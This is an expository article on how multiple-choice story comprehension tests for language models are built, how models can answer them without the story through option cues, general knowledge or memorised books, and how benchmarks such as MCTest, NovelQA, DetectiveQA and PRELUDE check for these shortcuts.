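# Multiple-choice tests of story comprehension for language models: how they are built, how they can be answered without the story, and how they are checked

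## What a story comprehension test is meant to measure

In a story comprehension test, someone reads a short narrative and then answers questions about it. In the multiple-choice form, the reader picks one of several answers to each question. Schools have given children such tests for generations. Artificial intelligence researchers borrowed the format to measure how well computer programs follow a story, and they now use it on language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text. Schools and researchers both like multiple choice because marking it takes no judgement. This matters most for "why" questions, because people accept many different explanations of the same event and written answers are slow to grade.

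The format is convenient, but a correct answer does not show how the person or program chose it, and some ways of choosing it do not involve following the story.

### The parts of an item

Here is a three-sentence story, invented for illustration, with one question:

> Rosa's brother kept borrowing her bicycle without asking. On Saturday she carried its front wheel up to her bedroom, then caught the bus to the lake. When she got home, his shoes stood by the door, caked in mud.
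>
> Why did Rosa take the front wheel to her bedroom?
>
> A) To mend a puncture
> B) To stop her brother riding the bicycle
> C) To make the bicycle fit on the bus
> D) To clean the mud off it

A question and its options make up an *item*. The option that counts as correct, here B, is the *key*. The wrong options are *distractors*, and a good distractor appeals to a reader who has not understood the story. People often take wheels off bicycles to mend punctures, so A attracts a reader who answers from general knowledge. C draws on the bus trip in the same sentence, and D on the mud. The story doesn't state B, so a reader has to connect the wheel with the brother and work out that Rosa had a plan. A reader who guesses blindly has a one-in-four chance of getting an item like this right.

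### What a reader builds from a story

According to Zwaan and Radvansky's 1998 review, *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, until the early 1980s many cognitive psychologists thought of comprehension as storing a representation of the text. That changed with two 1983 books, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and the other by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch, who all argued that readers also represent the situation the text describes. Johnson-Laird called this representation a *mental model*, and van Dijk and Kintsch called it a *situation model*.

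A 1972 experiment by Bransford, Barclay and Franks shows the difference between remembering words and remembering a situation. They had people listen to sentences and later asked which ones they had heard. One sentence put three turtles on a floating log, with a fish swimming beneath "them". People who heard it often believed they had heard that the fish swam beneath "it", the log. People who heard that the turtles were beside the log rarely made this mistake, even though the same word was changed. When the turtles are on the log, a fish beneath them is also beneath the log, so changing the word doesn't change the scene, as it does when they are beside the log.

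Psychologists usually give a mental model five dimensions: time, place, cause, motive, and who is involved, but readers do not attend to them all equally. Zwaan and Radvansky found a great deal of evidence that people routinely keep track of causes, but no strong evidence that they keep track of places unless asked to. In one series of studies, Murray Singer and colleagues had people read either that Mark poured a bucket of water on a bonfire or that he placed the bucket beside it, and then that the bonfire went out. Readers of the first version were quicker to confirm that water extinguishes fire, apparently because they had just used that fact to connect the two events. Tom Trabasso, Paul van den Broek and others describe many such connections as a *causal network*, a diagram that links events, states and goals when one helped bring about another.

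Characters' goals connect many of the events in a story. When a character decides to knit a sweater, readers can easily recall that goal until she finishes the sweater. Readers also infer goals that the text doesn't state, but they don't infer every plausible detail. If they read that Roger went to the grocery store, they infer that he wanted groceries, but not that he drove there. In the bicycle story, the borrowing gives Rosa a goal, which explains the part about the wheel. A reader who makes that connection can answer questions that aren't in the item, such as whether the brother got muddy while riding her bicycle.

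All this takes knowledge from outside the story. Psychologists call general knowledge of how a familiar kind of situation usually goes a *script*. A reader can use a restaurant script, which covers menus, ordering and paying, to build a mental model of one particular lunch. Readers with more of this kind of knowledge do better. In a study by Schneider and Körkel, third-graders who were soccer experts recalled 54% of the ideas in a text about a match, while seventh-graders who knew little about soccer recalled 42%. A test that tried to exclude general knowledge altogether would therefore exclude part of comprehension, but a reader who answers from the script instead of the story has not shown that they understood the story.

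### A definition of pattern matching that a test can check

Sceptics often say that a model which scores well was "only pattern matching". This claim can be tested if *pattern matching* means reaching the right answer by a method that would lead to the same option if the story were missing or changed, even where the change has made that option wrong. Without such a definition, the claim is hard to examine, because a human reader who recognises a familiar kind of family quarrel is also matching a pattern.

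Both halves apply to the Rosa example. If a model still chooses B with any regularity without the story, it is getting that answer from somewhere else. If the story's first sentence is replaced with one saying that the front tyre had gone flat on Friday, the best answer becomes A, and a model that still chooses B was not following events.

A model can answer questions about a story without relying on the text it is given in three main ways. First, it can use cues in the options. The correct answer may be longer than the wrong ones, more carefully worded, or the only one that makes sense. *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues, 2020) lists such hints as a persistent problem of the multiple-choice format. Second, it can use general knowledge. Anyone can answer why a man opened his umbrella without being told about the weather. Third,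 it can use its memory of the text. A model trained on a famous fable and commentary about it can answer from the commentary, and may still do so when the version it is given has a different ending.

Removing the story does not expose every shortcut. A program that picks the option sharing the most words with the story will fail without the story, so a tester might conclude that it had understood what it read. A small edit that reverses who did what to whom exposes this shortcut, since the word counts barely change. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, presents a test based on this principle. Its items are pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the difference changes what an ambiguous expression, such as a pronoun, refers to.

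### Scores and the conclusions people draw from them

Test designers use the word *validity* for whether a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. The same score can support a narrow conclusion better than a broad one. If a model gets 90% on questions about children's stories, that is some evidence of how well it understands such stories, but concluding that it can follow a witness statement would require more evidence.

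A test can fail to measure comprehension because it rewards something else, which can happen by any of the routes above, or because it covers too little. Dunietz and colleagues make the second criticism. They argue that designers of reading tests for machines have looked for questions that seem hard, much as if a would-be sprinter trained by copying whatever gym exercises looked most strenuous. They want designers to decide first what a reader of the passage ought to understand. For stories, they propose four kinds of content: where things are, when events happen, how events cause other events, and how characters' beliefs, desires and emotions lead them to act. A test confined to causes and motives covers two of the four, so its scores give little evidence of whether a model understands the other two.

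They add that question writers seldom ask about what seems obvious to them, and that examinations written for humans also leave it out. This omission does little harm when testing children, because a child who can explain Rosa's motive surely knows that nobody can ride a bicycle with one wheel. A program that can answer the harder question might still fail the easier one, so somebody has to check.

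If a designer removes every item that general knowledge could answer, the remaining stories may all be ones in which people behave oddly. The test is then hard to pass without reading the stories, but it no longer measures whether a model can follow a story about ordinary events.

### From Schank's programs to MCTest

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale built SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism, a program that answered questions about stories. It used a restaurant script to process stories about eating out. Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* reproduces a session from 1975 in which the story has John order lobster, get quick service, leave a large tip and go. Asked what John ate, SAM answered "Lobster", although the story never mentions him eating. Asked why he paid the bill, it answered that it was so that he could leave.

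The program produced that second answer using the restaurant script's fixed hierarchy of goals, with eating at the top and steps such as being seated, ordering and paying beneath it. For a "why" question about a routine act, it found the act in the hierarchy and replied with the next goal up or the next one at the same level, for example that the hostess brought a menu so that John could order. Those replies would be the same for any restaurant story, or for none, so by the definition above they are pattern matching. Other answers did depend on the text. SAM could identify the hostess, not the waiter, as the person who brought the menu, and it could explain an order for a hamburger by the kitchen's lack of hot dogs. Lehnert also gives a case that scripts could not handle, in which a waiter drops a hamburger on the floor and John eats it anyway. Asked why he ate it, a person would guess that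 John never saw it fall, but in Lehnert's account, finding such an explanation was far from a solved problem.

Lehnert still held that question answering was the right test. Her *Human and Computational Question Answering* (1977) calls it "the strongest possible demonstration of text comprehension". But the evidence consisted of demonstrations rather than measured performance. In a review of her book *The Process of Question Answering* (1978), Lance Miller of IBM complained that it contained almost no performance data and no way to tell where the system would break down.

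The philosopher John Searle makes a deeper objection in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), using Schank's work as his example. He imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of writing in Chinese, a language he does not know. Rules in English tell him which symbols to hand out in response to others, based only on their shapes. He does not know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call the symbols he hands back answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands nothing of the story. He concludes that a computer running the same program understands nothing either.

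Many of Searle's critics replied that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and throw the paper away, and would still not understand Chinese. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque challenged that answer by asking what the rule book would have to contain, using addition in place of Chinese. A book that listed the sum of every possible set of twenty ten-digit numbers would let someone produce sums without adding, but it would need 10<sup>200</sup> entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. A pamphlet of rules for adding digits and carrying would also work, but anyone who learned those rules would have learned to add. Levesque argues that Searle therefore cannot simply assume that a rule book good enough for Chinese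 would leave its user ignorant of Chinese.

His argument concerns unrestricted conversation, and he grants that a restricted test can be passed by trickery. A fixed multiple-choice test is about as restricted as a test can be. The answer key to 2,000 items is 2,000 letters, which fit on a page. To rule out lookup, test designers have to use stories that were not in the model's training data, or alter ones that were.

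A better test cannot answer Searle's argument, because he stipulates that the room's answers match a native speaker's, so no test item could tell the two apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his narrow conclusion as the claim that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but cannot produce real understanding. No test score could confirm or refute that claim. When critics point out that we also judge other people by their behaviour, Searle replies that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do.

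A test can still determine whether answers depend on the story, which is a separate question from whether the model understands the story in Searle's sense. Searle's own example shows the difference. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying. In another, the man is pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, Schank's programs, as Searle describes them, could answer no for the first story and yes for the second, as people do. Their answers depended on the story, whatever understanding they lacked. A model that answered yes both times would fail at this much more basic task, and a test can detect that failure.

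By the end of the 1990s, researchers were measuring performance as Miller had wanted, by scoring programs on how well they picked out the sentence in a story that answered a question. In *MCTest*, Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) gave story tests for machines the multiple-choice form that later tests have built on. They paid online workers to write short stories that a seven-year-old could follow, each with four questions and four options per question. The larger of their two sets, MC500, has 500 stories and 2,000 questions. They asked for fiction so that the answers would typically be found only in the story. At least two questions per story had to draw on more than one sentence. If the correct option used words from the story, at least two wrong options had to as well, so that a program couldn't just look for the one option that appeared in the text.

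Richardson and colleagues then tried a program that matched words without understanding them. It scored each option by how closely the words of the question and the option clustered in the story. On MC500 it got about 58% right, compared with 25% for guessing and 96.9% for human raters. It got 55.5% on the questions that supposedly needed several sentences and 60.4% on the others, so requiring several sentences made word matching only slightly less accurate. In the paper's sample story, a turtle named James steals pudding and fries and finally decides to behave. The four questions cover his name, what he took off the shelves, where he went next and what he did after that, but not why he changed.

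## Choosing which causes and motives to ask about

Question writers for other tests have also tended to ask what happened rather than why. In NarrativeQA, readers answer questions about books and film scripts in their own words. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) report in *QuALITY* that more than 60% of these questions ask "what" or "who" and fewer than 10% ask for a reason. NarrativeQA's writers worked from plot summaries, and their answers average about five words. For QuALITY, a multiple-choice test, Pang and colleagues had writers read the text itself, and about a quarter of the questions ask why.

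FairytaleQA has a similar share. Education experts wrote its 10,580 questions about 278 children's stories and labelled each one by topic, such as setting, feeling or causal relationship. *Advancing Question Generation with Joint Narrative and Difficulty Control* (Leite and Lopes Cardoso, 2025) reports that 28% of the training questions are labelled causal. The comparison is loose, because a question can be about a motive without using the word "why", as in "What was the fox hoping for?" Leite and Lopes Cardoso also estimated how hard the questions were by giving them to five question-answering programs. More than half of the causal questions were in the hardest of five levels, against 12% of the questions about setting. Some of that gap may come from the marking, because the programs extracted their answers from the text and got credit only if the wording was close to the expert's. This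 is a poor way to mark a motive that the text never states.

Dunietz and colleagues argue that writers who aren't told what to cover tend to produce simple questions that a reader can answer by matching words. A designer can instead work out what caused what in the story, then choose which of those connections to ask about.

### Finding the causes in a story

Psychologists first described the causes in a story as a chain from the opening to the outcome. Each event in the chain could have only one cause and one consequence, and the people drawing it relied on intuition to decide what counted as a cause. The causal network that Trabasso and van den Broek described in 1985 lets an event have several causes and several consequences, and it has explicit conditions for drawing a link. Cevasco and van den Broek (2019), in *Contributions of Causality Processing Models to the Study of Discourse Comprehension*,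 list three conditions. The cause must not come after its effect, it must still be in force when the effect occurs, as a goal is while a character pursues it, and it must be necessary for the effect. The designer checks necessity by asking whether the effect would have happened without the cause, and the cause meets the condition if the answer is no.

The question is what would have happened in this particular story. *The role of causal discourse structure in narrative writing* (van den Broek, Linzie and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of Jimmy, who opens a door and walks through it. The door must have been shut, since he had to open it, so in this story opening it was necessary for walking through. If Jimmy then adjusts his collar, there is no link, because he could have done that anyway.

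Necessity alone counts too many things as causes. Jimmy could not have walked through the doorway if nobody had built the house, but readers would not accept that as the reason he did. Van den Broek and colleagues therefore also consider *sufficiency*. A is sufficient for B if B is likely to follow in the circumstances of the story. Going through the doorway was necessary for slamming the door behind him, but it wasn't sufficient, since Jimmy could have done many other things next. A causal link is strongest when the cause is both necessary and sufficient.

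The network has four kinds of link. A goal *motivates* an attempt to reach it. An event can *psychologically cause* a character's inner reaction, or *physically cause* a change in the state of a person or an object. An event *enables* another when it is necessary but not sufficient for it.

Readers' judgements fit these conditions fairly well. Trabasso, van den Broek and Suh had students rate the causal connection between pairs of statements from stories. Ratings were high for pairs that met all the conditions and lower for pairs that failed one, especially when the supposed cause came after the effect. *Network Representations of Causal Relations in Memory for Narrative Texts* (1993) reports that people recognised a statement from a story faster after seeing a causally linked statement than after seeing an unrelated one. This happened even when the linked statements were far apart in the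 story, which fits a network but not a single chain.

People also recall events with many causal links more often, rate them as more important and include them more often in summaries, so these events are good candidates for questions. *Causal Connections Predict Event Memory* (Parra and Radvansky, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that people remember events with more consequences better than events with more causes. Jimmy's collar has neither causes nor consequences, so a question about it would test memory for a stray detail.

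Deciding what counts as a link still takes judgement. Van den Broek and colleagues had 30 students write continuations at 16 points in a story, and two judges decided whether each continuation had a causal link to the sentence before it. The judges agreed 91% of the time, which leaves enough disagreement that it is worth having two people draw the network separately and compare.

### A worked example

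The following story, invented for illustration, has two motives that a reader must infer:

> Jonas gave his sister Mara his only concert ticket. The neighbour said her daughter would be singing and she could not get in. Mara slipped the ticket under the neighbour's door. When Jonas asked about the concert, Mara said she had lost the ticket.

One reasonable version of its network has nine links. Italics mark what the reader has to supply.

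| Cause | Effect | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas gives Mara his only ticket | Mara slips the ticket under the neighbour's door | Enabling |
| The neighbour cannot get in to hear her daughter | *Mara wants the neighbour to hear her daughter* | Psychological |
| *Mara wants the neighbour to hear her daughter* | Mara slips the ticket under the neighbour's door | Motivational |
| Mara slips the ticket under the neighbour's door | *Mara has no ticket and misses the concert* | Physical |
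| Jonas gives Mara his only ticket | Jonas asks about the concert | Enabling |
| Jonas gives Mara his only ticket | *Mara wants to hide what she did with it* | Psychological |
| Mara slips the ticket under the neighbour's door | *Mara wants to hide what she did with it* | Psychological |
| Jonas asks about the concert | Mara says she lost the ticket | Enabling |
| *Mara wants to hide what she did with it* | Mara says she lost the ticket | Motivational |

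Each link passes the counterfactual test. For example, if the neighbour had already had a seat, Mara would have had no reason to help her, and if Mara had kept the ticket, she would have had nothing to hide from Jonas. Six of the nine links begin or end with something the story doesn't state, so a reader who remembered all four sentences word for word could still miss most of the links.

To turn a link into an item, the writer asks about the effect and uses the cause as the key. Three of the links give these questions, with their keys in brackets:

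1. Why did Mara slip the ticket under the neighbour's door? (So that the neighbour could hear her daughter sing.)
2. Why did Mara miss the concert? (She had given her ticket away.)
3. Why did Mara say she had lost the ticket? (So that Jonas would not find out she had given it away.)

The question about the missed concert is harder than it looks, because the story's only explanation comes from Mara and is false. A reader who believes the last sentence will answer that she lost the ticket. To answer the question about what she told Jonas, a reader needs at least two earlier facts: the ticket was a present from him, and she gave it to someone else.

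The network also helps a writer spot supposedly wrong options that are actually true. If A was necessary for B, and B for C, then A was necessary for C. "Because Jonas had given her a ticket" is therefore a true, if remote, cause of Mara's lie. Nobody would offer it as an explanation, but a test that marked it wrong would penalise a true statement about causes. "Because Jonas asked about the concert" has the same problem, since his question prompted her to reply, even though it doesn't explain why she lied.

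### What kind of inference a question needs

Readers probably work out many causes and motives before anyone asks about them. Graesser, Singer and Trabasso (1994), in *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension*, propose that readers make an effort after meaning but infer only part of what they could. In an earlier statement of the theory, *A Theory of Inference Generation During Text Comprehension* (1993), that effort includes explaining why the actions and events in a text occur. If this is right, a good "why" question tests an inference that an attentive reader has already made, while a question about the colour of the neighbour's door would test a detail that no reader needed to imagine.

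The theory distinguishes several types of inference, which test designers can use as a checklist. ROAR-Inference, part of Stanford University's ROAR reading assessment, uses four of them. A *causal-antecedent* inference identifies the earlier event that caused something, such as the gift that made Mara miss the concert. A *superordinate-goal* inference identifies what a character is ultimately trying to achieve, such as keeping Jonas from finding out. A *state* inference concerns what a character feels or is like, for example that Mara is generous. A *referential* inference identifies who or what a word refers to. In "she could not get in", "she" has to be the neighbour, because a singer can normally get into her own concert.

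Answering questions about causes and motives mostly requires causal-antecedent and goal inferences, but a mistake about whom a word refers to can make both wrong. A reader who thinks the daughter was shut out will misunderstand why Mara gave up her ticket. If a model gets the motive wrong, a simple question about who could not get in would help show whether this was the mistake.

ROAR-Inference also divides its questions by the relation they ask about. *Logical* questions ask why or how something happened, and cover both causes and motives. In one example, a photographer gets great pictures of dolphins even when only one is there, and the correct answer is that dolphins are social animals. *Informational* questions ask who, what, where or when, such as what happens when a certain beetle sees another beetle (it turns green). *Evaluative* questions ask about themes, lessons and values, such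 as what a villager learned by sharing his yam harvest. An evaluative question about Mara might ask whether she cares more about kindness than honesty, but careful readers could disagree about that, so it would not suit an item with only one correct answer.

Questions also differ in where their answers come from. The answer to a *text-explicit* question is in the text, with a grammatical link to the question. "What did Mara say had happened to the ticket?" is text-explicit because its answer completes a phrase in the last sentence. To answer a *text-implicit* question, such as "Why did Mara miss the concert?", the reader has to connect separate pieces of the text. To answer a *script-implicit* question, the reader has to add general knowledge. For example, explaining Mara's lie requires knowing that people can be hurt when someone gives away their present.

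ROAR's example of a text-implicit question shows how easily an enabling condition can be mistaken for a motive. A team wins a championship, and the coach shares her trophy with the team. The question is why she shared it, and the answer is that the team won. This answer passes the counterfactual test, since without the win there would presumably have been no trophy to share. But she could have won the trophy and kept it. Her motive for sharing it was presumably something like gratitude, and that should be the correct answer to a question about her motive.

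Requiring an inference does not guarantee a hard question. ROAR cites analyses in which inferential questions were harder than literal ones on average, but the two types overlapped considerably in difficulty. For testing models, the source of the answer matters more than the difficulty. Text-explicit questions can often be answered by matching words, and script-implicit ones from general knowledge. A script-implicit question is safer when it also needs a fact that only the story supplies. For example, a model may already know that people hide things that might hurt someone, but it needs the story to know what Mara had to hide.

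### Places, times and the obvious

Besides causes and motives, Dunietz and colleagues want tests to cover places and times. They intend these four as a minimum, which leaves out matters such as the story's message. For each story, an annotator writes what they call a *record of understanding*, which sets out in plain English what a reader should understand about all four. Question writers then write an item for each fact in the record. A record for the Mara story would include the ticket's movements from Jonas to Mara to the neighbour's floor. It would also note that Mara had already given the ticket away when Jonas asked about the concert. Her motive depends on that timing, though few people would think to ask a child about it. If she had still had the ticket, her answer to Jonas would need a different explanation.

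Dunietz and colleagues tried the method with five annotators and 12 stories. The annotators agreed more about places when they sketched each scene first. When explaining causes and motives, they used similar facts and general rules but divided the explanations into different steps and sometimes left out what seemed self-evident. To combine several annotators' records, Dunietz and colleagues suggest weighting each fact by the number of annotators who mentioned it.

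They then built a small test from two stories in RACE, a set of reading questions from English-learning materials for Chinese school students. The test had 201 questions with about five options each, and 71% of the questions were about causes or motives. The rest were about places or times. Many of the wrong options reused words from the passage or altered the correct answer slightly to change its meaning. The questions came in 98 groups, mostly pairs, and the questions in each group asked for the same information in different words. Two colleagues without technical degrees took the test, and so did XLNet, a 2019 language model that scored about 82% on RACE's own questions after training on RACE.

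XLNet answered 37% of the questions correctly, compared with 15% for guessing and 96% for the human readers. When Dunietz and colleagues gave credit for a group of versions of the same question only if every version was answered correctly, the human score fell to 93% and XLNet's fell to 20%. XLNet would have scored about 14% on pairs (0.37 × 0.37) if its correct answers had been scattered at random, and near 37% if they had not depended on the wording. Its actual score is closer to 14%, which suggests that many of its correct answers did depend on the wording.

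A test with two stories, two human readers and one old model is weak evidence of how well today's models read. But asking for the same fact twice is still an easy way to find unstable answers. The results by question type also support asking about what seems obvious. XLNet scored 25 percentage points above guessing on causes and motives but only 13 points above on places and times, even though human readers got 93% of the place and time questions right.

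### The contrast inside "why"

A "why" question asks why one thing happened rather than another. Philosophers and psychologists call the alternative the *foil*, and questioners usually leave it unstated. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he is said to have replied, "because that's where the money is". He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly. Dunietz and colleagues include the foil in their records, so "Why did Rover come inside?" becomes "Why did Rover come inside, rather than staying where he was?" Their annotators then trace two parallel sequences of events, one leading to what the dog did and one to what he would otherwise have done.

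One of the questions about Mara, why she slipped the ticket under the door, has this problem. She might have given the ticket away rather than keeping it because she wanted the neighbour to hear her daughter, and left it under the door rather than handing it over because she wanted no thanks or feared that the neighbour would refuse it. If both explanations were among the options, a reader who followed the story perfectly could still choose the one marked wrong.

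Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people choose the foil, the contrast they think a questioner has in mind. They used 15 short scenarios. In one, Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group of participants read a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three contrasts the questioner had in mind. Other groups read the same scenarios and judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead best predicted the contrast people chose, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what people expected to happen next. Before settling on a "why" question, item writers can therefore ask a few readers what the character could have done instead. If the readers give different answers, the question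 needs rewording.

Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the task to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B chose the same contrast as most people in 12 of the 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.2 did so in 10. Two much smaller models did so in six and five, and picking at random would give about five. There were few scenarios, participants could choose only from the contrasts they were given, and newer models may do better. Still, the results mean that a model can follow the story and get a "why" item wrong because it has answered a different question.

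Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people asking chatbots "why" questions may need to state the contrast. This works well in "Why did Mara give the neighbour the ticket instead of using it herself?" But "Why did Mara say she had lost the ticket instead of telling Jonas the truth?" reveals that she was lying, which is the main thing a reader has to work out, and someone who had never seen the story could then guess that she was hiding something. In such cases it is better to keep the question short and write options that all answer the same contrast.

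### When readers disagree about a motive

Even when the contrast is settled, careful readers may explain an action in different ways. Mara may have lied to spare Jonas's feelings, to avoid a quarrel, or to keep the neighbour from hearing about her gift. The four sentences don't give enough information to choose between these motives.

*NarraBench* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) treats such disagreement as normal. It divides the understanding of narratives into 50 tasks under four headings: the story itself, who narrates it, how the telling is organised, and the social setting in which someone tells it. It also classifies each task by how much acceptable answers may vary. *Deterministic* tasks have one correct answer, such as a character's name. *Consensus* tasks, such as identifying how two characters are related, have answers that mostly cluster together. *Perspectival* tasks have a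 range of acceptable answers that depends on context. *NarraBench* classes both "Why is the character doing this right now?" and "What caused this event?" as perspectival.

Hamilton and colleagues then looked at 78 existing benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), of which 39 had openly available data. They estimate that these benchmarks cover about 27% of their taxonomy. All but two of the benchmarks used a deterministic method to settle the correct answer. Four were somewhat relevant to characters' motivation, and none qualified for causality. This gap is partly due to their selection criteria, which required ready-made code for testing any language model and so excluded many labelled datasets. FairytaleQA, which has thousands of causal questions, is not on their list of matching benchmarks. The 27% estimate also counts every task equally, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet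 measured how much each task matters to comprehension.

If motives depend on perspective, an item with a single key needs some justification. Writers can justify it by asking for no more than the story supports. "So that Jonas would not find out she had given it away" is true whether Mara was protecting his feelings, herself or her secret. "Because she was afraid of her brother" and "because she loved him too much to hurt him" both go further than the text. If either were a distractor beside the broader key, some readers would have good reason to choose it.

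It can also help to ask which explanation the story supports best, because this allows for others that are possible but weaker. Pang and colleagues had annotators confirm that one option was the most correct. Before writing any options, a writer can also have several people answer the question in their own words. If most of them give the same motive, the question is closer to what Hamilton and colleagues call consensus, and the shared answer can serve as the key. If they split, the writer can narrow the question, drop it, or accept more than one answer.

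The characters whose motives readers dispute are often the hardest to understand, so dropping every disputed question would remove some of the most demanding ones. A designer who wants to keep them could record how many readers choose each explanation and compare a model's choices with that distribution. For a test that accepts only one answer per question, it is simpler to ask only about motives that readers agree on and to say so when reporting the score.

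## Choosing stories the model has not read and cannot predict

Even a well-chosen question about a motive does not test comprehension if the model can answer it without being given the story. A model can do this if the story was in its training data or if the events unfold the way they usually do. Test authors have five main sources of stories, and each has at least one of these problems.

| Source | What it costs | How a model could answer without following the story |
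|---|---|---|
| Classic fiction | The text is free, but question writers must know the book | Memory of the book or of summaries and study guides |
| Recent novels | Buying and reading each book | Reviews and summaries; later models may also have trained on the book |
| Commissioned or unpublished stories | Finding and paying writers | Familiar plots |
| Stories generated from a template | Programming, then checking the prose | Regularities in the template |
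| Very short passages | A few minutes' writing each | General knowledge, since a few sentences leave little room for surprises |

### What a model remembers of a book

*Contamination* is the presence of a story, or discussion of it, in a model's training data. Reviews and study guides often explain a character's motives more plainly than the novel does, so contamination may especially affect questions about motives.

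Testers look for contamination with a *closed-book check*, giving a model a book's title and a question but no text. *NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested models with and without the text of 89 novels, 65 of them out of copyright. GPT-4 chose the correct option for 61% of the questions without the novel and 72% with it. When it had to write its own answers, it got 34% right without the novel and 47% with it.

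GPT-4 is an old model now, but its scores are a useful example of how to interpret such a check. The 61% overstates what GPT-4 remembered, because blind guessing gets 25% on four options and some wrong options may be easy to reject. The written answers measure memory better because there are no options to help. The scores with the novel are probably too low, because Wang and colleagues cut off the ends of novels that didn't fit within GPT-4's limit of 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The novels averaged over 200,000 tokens.

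*DetectiveQA* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) ran the check on detective novels, giving models the title and author but not the text. GPT-4 scored 43% without the text and 74% with it. Claude 3 Opus scored 23% without the text, slightly worse than guessing, and 82% with it. It may have declined to answer some questions, in which case its low score is weak evidence of what it remembered.

In *Beyond Linear Context*, Fu (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, on 234 of these questions in September 2026. Given only the questions and options, without titles, it got 94 right, or 40%. This suggests that much of GPT-4's 43% came from something other than memory, though the comparison is rough because the models and question sets differ, and characters' names may have identified some of the books. For example, one sample question from DetectiveQA asks why a woman disappeared. The options are that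 she left voluntarily, met an untimely end, eloped or lost her memory. Someone who knows that this is a detective novel would probably guess the second, which is correct.

Fu then reported results separately for the 140 questions that the model had got wrong without the book. With the best method of finding relevant passages, the model scored 54% on all 234 questions but 43% on these 140. When given only the last 50,000 characters of the novel, it scored 46% and 34%. The scores on the full set alone would not have shown these drops.

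Fu describes the 140 as questions that no model can answer without the book, but only this one small model was tested. The filter also removes good questions when the model guesses correctly. If the model knew some answers and guessed at random on the rest, it knew about 47 and guessed another 47 correctly, so about half of the questions it answered correctly may have needed the book.

Du, Hu and colleagues used a stricter filter in *SagaScale* (January 2026). They had a model write 11,584 questions about 103 novels, using encyclopedia summaries and passages from the books. Then they gave four leading models each question with only the novel's title, and dropped the question if any of the four answered correctly. After this and some other checks, 1,124 questions remained. The models they tested on these questions scored between 4% and 12% without the books. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10% without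 the books and 80% with them. Models have to write short phrases as answers rather than choose from a list, so blind guessing would score close to zero.

The four models used for filtering were also among those tested, so their low closed-book scores are partly a result of the filter. Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered every surviving question wrong during filtering, yet it got about one in ten right when Du and colleagues tested it again. Either its answers or the marking varied between runs, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. A newer model may also recall material that these four did not, so a tester who relies on such a filter needs to rerun it with each new generation of models.

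The rules for choosing books and questions probably made filtering harder, because they favoured material that people have written about online. Every novel had to have an informative page on Wikipedia or its Chinese counterpart, Baidu Baike, and Du and colleagues dropped questions whose keywords brought up few search results.

### Asking something new about a famous novel

*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses well-known novels but asks questions that no study guide answers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 invented backstories for characters in 13 books, including *Rebecca* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. Each item describes one event from a backstory and asks whether it is consistent with the novel. Four annotators, who had read their books several times, labelled 795 of these events, spending about ten minutes on each. They judged 434 consistent and 361 contradictory.

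Two of the examples are about Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*. In one, he enters the University of Bologna at 12, which the novel never mentions but which fits his character. In the other, he goes to Goa, where he studies an ancient Indian medical text and begins to develop expertise in poisons. Yu and colleagues count this as a contradiction, mainly because Faria never shows such expertise in the novel. A careful reader could object that he might have had it without showing it. Such cases may help explain why three people who knew the books well agreed with the labels on only 82% of a 100-item sample.

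On the same sample, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model, 68.7%, without any text from the novels. Guessing would give 50%. When Yu and colleagues gave Gemini 40 excerpts from the relevant book, its accuracy fell to 63.3%. They also checked whether the models' reasons were valid. In its best run without the book, Gemini gave a correct answer for a valid reason on 43% of items, compared with 79% for the human readers.

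PRELUDE therefore makes memorised commentary less useful, but a model can still draw on what it remembers of the plot, and it may also judge whether a backstory sounds plausible in general. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o about 100 questions from each of several tests without the text. It scored 77% on multiple-choice questions from ∞Bench, a long-text benchmark, and about 50% on DetectiveQA. Guessing would score 25% on both. On PRELUDE it scored 56%, much closer to the 50% expected from guessing.

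The excerpts came to about 20,000 tokens, a small part of a novel, so the whole book might have helped Gemini even though the excerpts did not. PRELUDE also has a narrow range for comparing models, because human readers score only 32 points above guessing, compared with 69 points on DetectiveQA.

### Finding stories that are new

A novel published after a model's training data was collected avoids contamination for a while. NoCha, another test based on novels, uses recent books for this reason, but Yu and colleagues point out that later models will have trained on them. Reading new novels also takes time. Xu and colleagues give three and a half hours as the average for a 100,000-word novel, and writing the questions takes longer still. Wang and colleagues kept the cost of their 2,305 questions to about $3,500 by recruiting mostly English literature students and letting them choose books they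 had already read. But models' training data often covers the books that students have read. Because of copyright, Wang and colleagues released only the public-domain novels, so anyone who wants to check a question about one of the others must find the book themselves.

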